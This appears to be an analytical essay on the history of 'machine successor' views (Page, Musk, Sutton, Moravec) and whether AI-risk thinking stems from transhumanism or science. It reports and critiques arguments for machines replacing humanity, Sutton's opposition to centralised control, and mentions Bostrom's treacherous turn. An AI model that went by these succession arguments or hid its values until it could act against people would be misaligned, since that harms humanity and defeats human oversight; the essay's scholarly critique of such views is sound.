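The best-known quarrel about machine successors was between two businessmen, Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* repeats a New York Times report that they argued at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, at a resort in California's Napa Valley. Page accused Musk of preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. According to the Times, Page expected people to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won.

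Musk gave a harsher version under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk attributed OpenAI's existence to the insult. The remark about extinction is Musk's account of what a friend said in private eleven years earlier, and it helped his case that he had helped start the company to protect humanity.

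The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against other animals. The charge of speciesism has the same weakness as Minsky's accusation of racism, since it applies to machines only if they have feelings and interests. Even then, people would have to give a machine's interests the same weight as a human's, but they would not be justified in sacrificing eight billion humans, who would still have interests too.

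Musk has since moved closer to the view he attributed to Page. In a 2014 tweet quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humanity was not just a biological bootloader. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people afterwards, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he is still concerned about safety.

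### How common the view is

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sutton's position "somewhat heterodox" in *Import AI 340* (2023). FeedBagel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* summarises a journalist's visit to a meeting of people who share the view, and calls the event niche. However, an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* argues that Page is not the only leading figure in the industry who is untroubled by the prospect of machine successors.

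These are impressions, and none of them shows what share of researchers welcome machine successors. Müller and Bostrom's survey does not show this either, because it asked AI researchers how good or bad they expected the outcome to be. Someone who expects a good outcome may be assuming that machines will stay obedient.

### What would happen to people now living

According to Clark, Sutton thinks people can arrange a "comfortable retirement" for humanity if they manage the transition carefully. But if the most intelligent beings end up with the power, as Sutton argues, humans will have no way to enforce the arrangement.

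Sutton's answer is cooperation. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, he opposes centralised control based on fear and recommends "decentralized cooperation" among both people and AIs. He made a similar case in Toronto in 2023, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, arguing that people with different goals usually manage to live together in peace, so AIs with their own goals might too. However, people cooperate partly because they need one another's work and can punish those who cheat. Neither reason would apply to machines that did every job better than people and that nobody could punish.

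Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage with Sutton, said there were virtually no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to accept, since people hunted Steller's sea cow to extinction within 30 years of its discovery in 1741. Duvenaud gives the gentler example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Many aristocrats did enjoy a comfortable retirement, but human laws protected them and the new rich were human too.

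Succession could also happen without killing anybody, if people chose to have fewer children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 8.3 billion people would take 33 generations, or about 1,000 years, to shrink to one person. This would meet the objection about people now living. But the machines would have to wait for centuries, and Moravec's argument from competition gives little reason to think they would.

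### Consent

In 1995 Platt asked Moravec about people who did not want machine successors, and the question has become more pressing now that the machines seem closer. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, asserts that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want superintelligence to take over, but cites no poll. Opposition is still probably widespread, and those who favour succession have not asked anyone's permission.

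A prediction that people will agree to a posthuman future once they understand what it offers is not consent, especially if they will have no power to refuse by then. Torres considers the prediction very doubtful, though some people might want such a future.

Sutton takes consent more seriously than Moravec did. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the change will happen whatever people want. The two could be compatible if people who refused could live as before, but this again depends on the goodwill of the machines. He also observed, correctly, that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or their own governments. But people generally regard this as an injustice, and it is a poor reason to give them even less say.

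### Experiences and values

Penrose asked in 1990 whether Moravec's machines would experience anything. According to the essay in Slashdot, supporters of succession usually answer that silicon and biology are only different materials, and that a conscious mind is worth the same in either. Even if they are right, this does not show that any particular machine is conscious. If the successors felt nothing, the light that Sutton hopes will continue would go out, however clever they were.

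If the machines did have experiences, people would owe them something. Sutton argued in Toronto that it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves and that some might deserve to be more like citizens, though he did not mean systems such as self-driving cars. This is a serious argument against forcing conscious machines to work. But treating machines as citizens would not require letting them replace humans, and people could also avoid enslaving such machines by not building them.

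The successors would also need good values. Patel proposed teaching AIs to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as parents teach children values without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether any values were universal. Patel did not think so, but said that people still gave their children a good education, and Sutton accepted that general principles might help.

The idea of a "worthy successor" is meant to answer all these objections. FeedBagel describes it as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly hand over control. By definition, people would have consented, and they could insist on a machine that had experiences and good values. But they would first have to recognise such a machine. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a language model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. Values are no easier to check, because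 of the treacherous turn that Bostrom described.

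## Whether the overlap refutes the two-lineage account

Moravec and Sutton both argued for machine successors while they held university posts, but scholars who study the origins of thinking about AI risk give little space to people like them. These scholars tend to overlook the scientists when they trace that thinking to transhumanist groups, and the transhumanism when they trace it to scientists.

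### Origins in a movement

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the online community around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve people's reasoning. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The pair came up with the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

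In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Globaia's digest of the paper lists some of their evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' email list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people would have more children than others.

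The digest lists Kurzweil as a leading singularitarian and Goertzel as the main Cosmist. It names neither Minsky nor Moravec, though the full paper may discuss them.

Huxley is an awkward ancestor for anyone who wants to keep the two lines apart, because he was an eminent scientist. The dates are awkward too. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and Russian Cosmism. Good had already sketched the intelligence explosion in 1959, and Minsky was forecasting machines with general intelligence in 1961. The movement may help explain why companies adopted AGI as a goal in the 2010s, but it cannot explain why scientists first wanted such machines.

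Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want to build AGI and people who want governments to prevent it. DAIR notes that Torres has argued that effective altruists and those who want to speed AI up have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of their hopes for the distant future, but they disagree about what to do now.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, claims more narrowly that transhumanists changed their public case to win respectability. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised them to stress safety and fair access to new technology. Gleiberman says they developed two humanitarian arguments, one about saving lives, for example by curing ageing, and the other about preventing catastrophes caused by the very technologies they wanted. In her account, effective altruism then carried the argument about catastrophes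 to donors and governments, acting as a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She calls the warnings a form of inoculation, in which people admit a project's dangers in advance to protect it from criticism.

Her best evidence is that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and five years later ChatGPT set off a race between companies. This is good evidence that spending on safety can speed up AI, but weaker evidence about motives, because donors who sincerely feared AI could have misjudged what OpenAI would do. The inoculation theory is also hard to test, since both praise for AGI and warnings about it count as promotion. Hughes's strategy could have made such warnings more prominent, but the warnings are older than the strategy. Minsky described the "ultimate risk" in 1984, and Bostrom treated control as an unsolved problem in 1998.

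Gleiberman traces contemporary transhumanism to Max More's Extropians. Her argument doesn't involve Minsky or Kurzweil, and she mentions Moravec only in a citation, for the hope that posthuman minds will spread through the galaxy. Yet Moravec was a robotics professor when he published the work she cites, *Mind Children*, with Harvard University Press, in the same year the Extropians started their magazine. She also writes that "intelligence explosion" has replaced "singularity" in recent years because people wanted to distance themselves from fringe rhetoric. If so, they returned to a phrase that Good had used in a scholarly series in 1965.

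Grba is at least as hostile, but his history starts with scientists. He reports that von Neumann considered runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it, and he acknowledges that Moravec was a robotics pioneer, but he does not mention Minsky. He discusses a movement only when he reaches Bostrom, whose work he attributes to a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism that aims to maximise total well-being.

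### Origins in science, or in both

Burden et al. divide the history into three periods. Speculation lasted until about 2000. Yudkowsky and Bostrom then used decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between uncertain outcomes, to make the arguments more precise. Since *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, researchers have increasingly tested ideas on real AI systems.

Their survey of the early period runs from Turing and Good to Vinge and Kurzweil but omits Minsky and Moravec. They introduce Bostrom as a Swedish philosopher who emerged in the 2000s, without mentioning that he helped found the World Transhumanist Association. These omissions make the history look tidier than it was. If they had included Moravec, the speculative period would contain the source of Bostrom's first estimate of when superintelligent machines might be possible.

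Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, focused on Moravec and Kurzweil in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) and gave Minsky less attention. He compared their forecasts with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter it in new, better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine, and intelligence eventually spreads through the universe.

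Geraci also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, and found that such visions mattered little to the daily work of most researchers there, although he thought popular books about them helped win the field prestige and money. On his account, the same ideas belonged both to a laboratory and to a quasi-religious culture. The comparison with religion helps explain Moravec's promise to resurrect the dead, but it helps less with his estimate of the brain's computing power, which other researchers could check and dispute.

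Fisher and Severini describe a different kind of mixture. They trace a set of assumptions from Vinge and Kurzweil to Bostrom and then to company leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They do not name Minsky or Moravec. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68% of respondents had attended conferences that the survey's authors ran, and Fisher and Severini suspect that the answers reintroduced singularitarian ideas. This probably had a limited effect on the dates, since the most cited AI authors gave a median date only ten years later than attendees of the AGI conference did.

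*The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) places Minsky among the scientists who discussed machine consciousness and treats transhumanism as a separate stream. That is sensible in a history organised by subject, but a historian who grouped people by what they hoped for would put Minsky with the transhumanists.

### The three requirements

The table applies the three requirements of a clean split, on people, places of publication and arguments, to the main figures. An argument needs a transhumanist premise if it fails for someone who sees no reason to go beyond human biology. Minsky's chess machine argument does not need one, because a person who wants to die at 75 in an unaltered body can still object to a computer that takes all the world's matter. The argument for uploading does need one, because such a person would have no reason to want it.

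| Figure | Post | Place of publication | Does the argument need transhumanist premises? | Documented influence on AI risk writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Statistician | Scholarly series | No | Vinge quoted his argument and built on it |
| Minsky | Professor at MIT | *Scientific American*; afterword to Vinge's novella | Loss of control: no. Uploading: yes | Drexler recalled the chess example; Russell and Norvig credited him with the Riemann version |
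| Moravec | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | University presses; *Extropy*; *Journal of Transhumanism* | Takeover: no. Uploading: yes | Bostrom used his figure for the brain |
| Vinge | Taught at San Diego State | NASA proceedings; *Whole Earth Review* | Warning: no. Amplifying intelligence: partly | Yudkowsky chose his life's work after reading him |
| Kurzweil | Inventor; later at Google | Popular books; his own website | Faster computers: no. Merger with machines: yes | Alarmed Joy |
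| De Garis | Researcher at ATR, Kyoto | *AI Magazine*; his own book | War: only that some people hold them | Little; Extropians discussed him |
| Warwick | Professor at Reading | Popular books; a medical journal for the implants | Takeover: no. Becoming cyborgs: yes | Little |
| Goertzel | Company founder; AGI conference organiser | AGI books and conferences; *A Cosmist Manifesto* | Building AGI: no. Trusting it: largely | Muehlhauser debated him |

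Some people belonged to both lineages, so the account's requirement that the lineages consist of different people is not met. Moravec was a professor who wrote for the Extropians' magazine and sent them a draft chapter, and Goertzel organised a scientific conference and chaired a transhumanist association. Minsky is a less certain case because the evidence is his opinions and his support for Drexler. The places of publication also overlap, most clearly for Moravec and Vinge.

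Good's case for an intelligence explosion would be just as strong or weak if the Extropians had never existed, but the later movement depended on scientists such as Good and Moravec. At least until the 2000s, therefore, only the scientists' arguments were independent. After that, ideas also passed from the movement to scientists, as when Stuart Russell discussed Bostrom's arguments in the book that Bengio read in draft.

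One part of Bostrom's case does need a transhumanist future. In a passage that Gleiberman quotes, Bostrom calculated that settling our region of the universe one second sooner would allow more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional human lives. Extinction would lose all of them, so he put safety ahead of speed. The transhumanist premise makes the stakes vastly larger, but the danger exists without it. A reader who rejects the premise and counts only people alive today still has a reason to care, because a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 83 million of the world's 8.3 billion people.

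### A few famous people

Eight people are too few to represent a whole field, and most AI researchers did not share their expectations. Goertzel admitted in 2007 that "the vast majority of academic and industry AI researchers remain deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's kind of optimism, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote. AAAI's panel reported much the same in 2009. Geraci's fieldwork found that even Moravec's own institute had not adopted his vision.

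This is a good reason not to call AI a transhumanist field. But whether the two lineages were separate depends on whether they had contact, and a few people can provide that. If 1,000 researchers ignore uploading but one writes a book about it that transhumanists read, the two groups have still had contact.

The objection would be stronger if all eight had been marginal to the later story. That story would change little without de Garis or Warwick, but Vinge gave Yudkowsky his reason to devote his life to the singularity, and Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec.

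### Ancestors of optimism

A critic might accept all these links and still argue that Moravec and Kurzweil are the ancestors of companies that want to build AGI, while safety research descends from people who worried about control. Moravec welcomed machine successors, and Kurzweil looked forward to humans merging with machines.

Some of those people did not rely on transhumanism. In a 1960 passage that Harris quotes, Wiener applied a contradiction in slavery to machines. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a more intelligent slave will insist more on doing things his own way. McCarthy's 1976 comments on which programs should have operational powers also show concern about control without any wish to go beyond human biology.

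The critic is right that Yudkowsky and Bostrom parted from the optimists over values. But an argument for AI risk also needs a reason to think that machines could become powerful enough to threaten everyone, and the two men kept that part of the optimists' forecast. Fisher and Severini similarly treat the question of whether AI will transform society as prior to whether the change will be good.

Minsky and Vinge also fit badly among the optimists, since both warned about such machines while wanting the technology and hoping to live far beyond a normal human lifespan.

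Gleiberman would accept this descent and conclude from it, more harshly, that the warnings still serve the old project. She writes that effective altruists consider it wrong-headed to halt or ban the development of superintelligent AI. This isn't true of Yudkowsky, who by 2025 wanted a worldwide halt.

### Prestige and evidence

Minsky's Turing Award was not an endorsement of his forecasts. Burden et al. report that Martin Rees, a leading astronomer, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". If a forecast is not scientific merely because a scientist makes it, the pioneers may belong to the subculture regardless of the posts they held.

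But the same standard would also disqualify the founders of the scientific lineage. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. He defended conjectures because they suggest useful research. Good's 1965 argument offered no data and no rate of improvement. Burden et al. themselves call nearly all thought on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative.

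A historian can define the scientific line by career or by method, but neither definition puts Turing and Good on one side and all of Moravec's work on the other. By career, Moravec belongs to the line as much as Turing does. If the historian instead includes only forecasts that rest on evidence, Turing's and Good's would be hard to include. Moravec's forecast of computer prices fits that definition better than either, because he based it on measured trends and it held up well, but his promise to resurrect the dead does not fit.

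### Origin and truth

Even a complete history of these ideas would not show whether AI is dangerous, because an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe Gebru and Torres's work as a "normative mapping" of where ideas about existential risk came from, and complain that such research leaves the plausibility of the predicted futures largely unexamined. In their own review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, they found many bold claims with little support.

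Critics can test the arguments without asking who invented them. Burden et al. describe an example about instrumental convergence from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who points out that most possible designs for an aeroplane have at least one open window, since only one arrangement has every window closed. With 100 windows, there are 2<sup>100</sup> arrangements, about 10<sup>30</sup>. Yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Similarly, even if most possible machines would seek power, the machines people build may not. This is a serious objection, although an engineer can see an open window more easily than a machine's hidden goal.

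Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on eugenics. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they say that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Someone who rejects their historical account could still accept this argument, and so could Yudkowsky.

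The origin of a view does matter when people rely on experts instead of examining the argument themselves. Ten forecasters who have each studied the brain provide more evidence than ten who copied Moravec's figure for the retina, because a mistake by Moravec would mislead everyone who copied him. The views of Wiener and Good are better evidence than those of writers who could have learned from the Extropians, because both men wrote about controlling intelligent machines decades before that movement existed.
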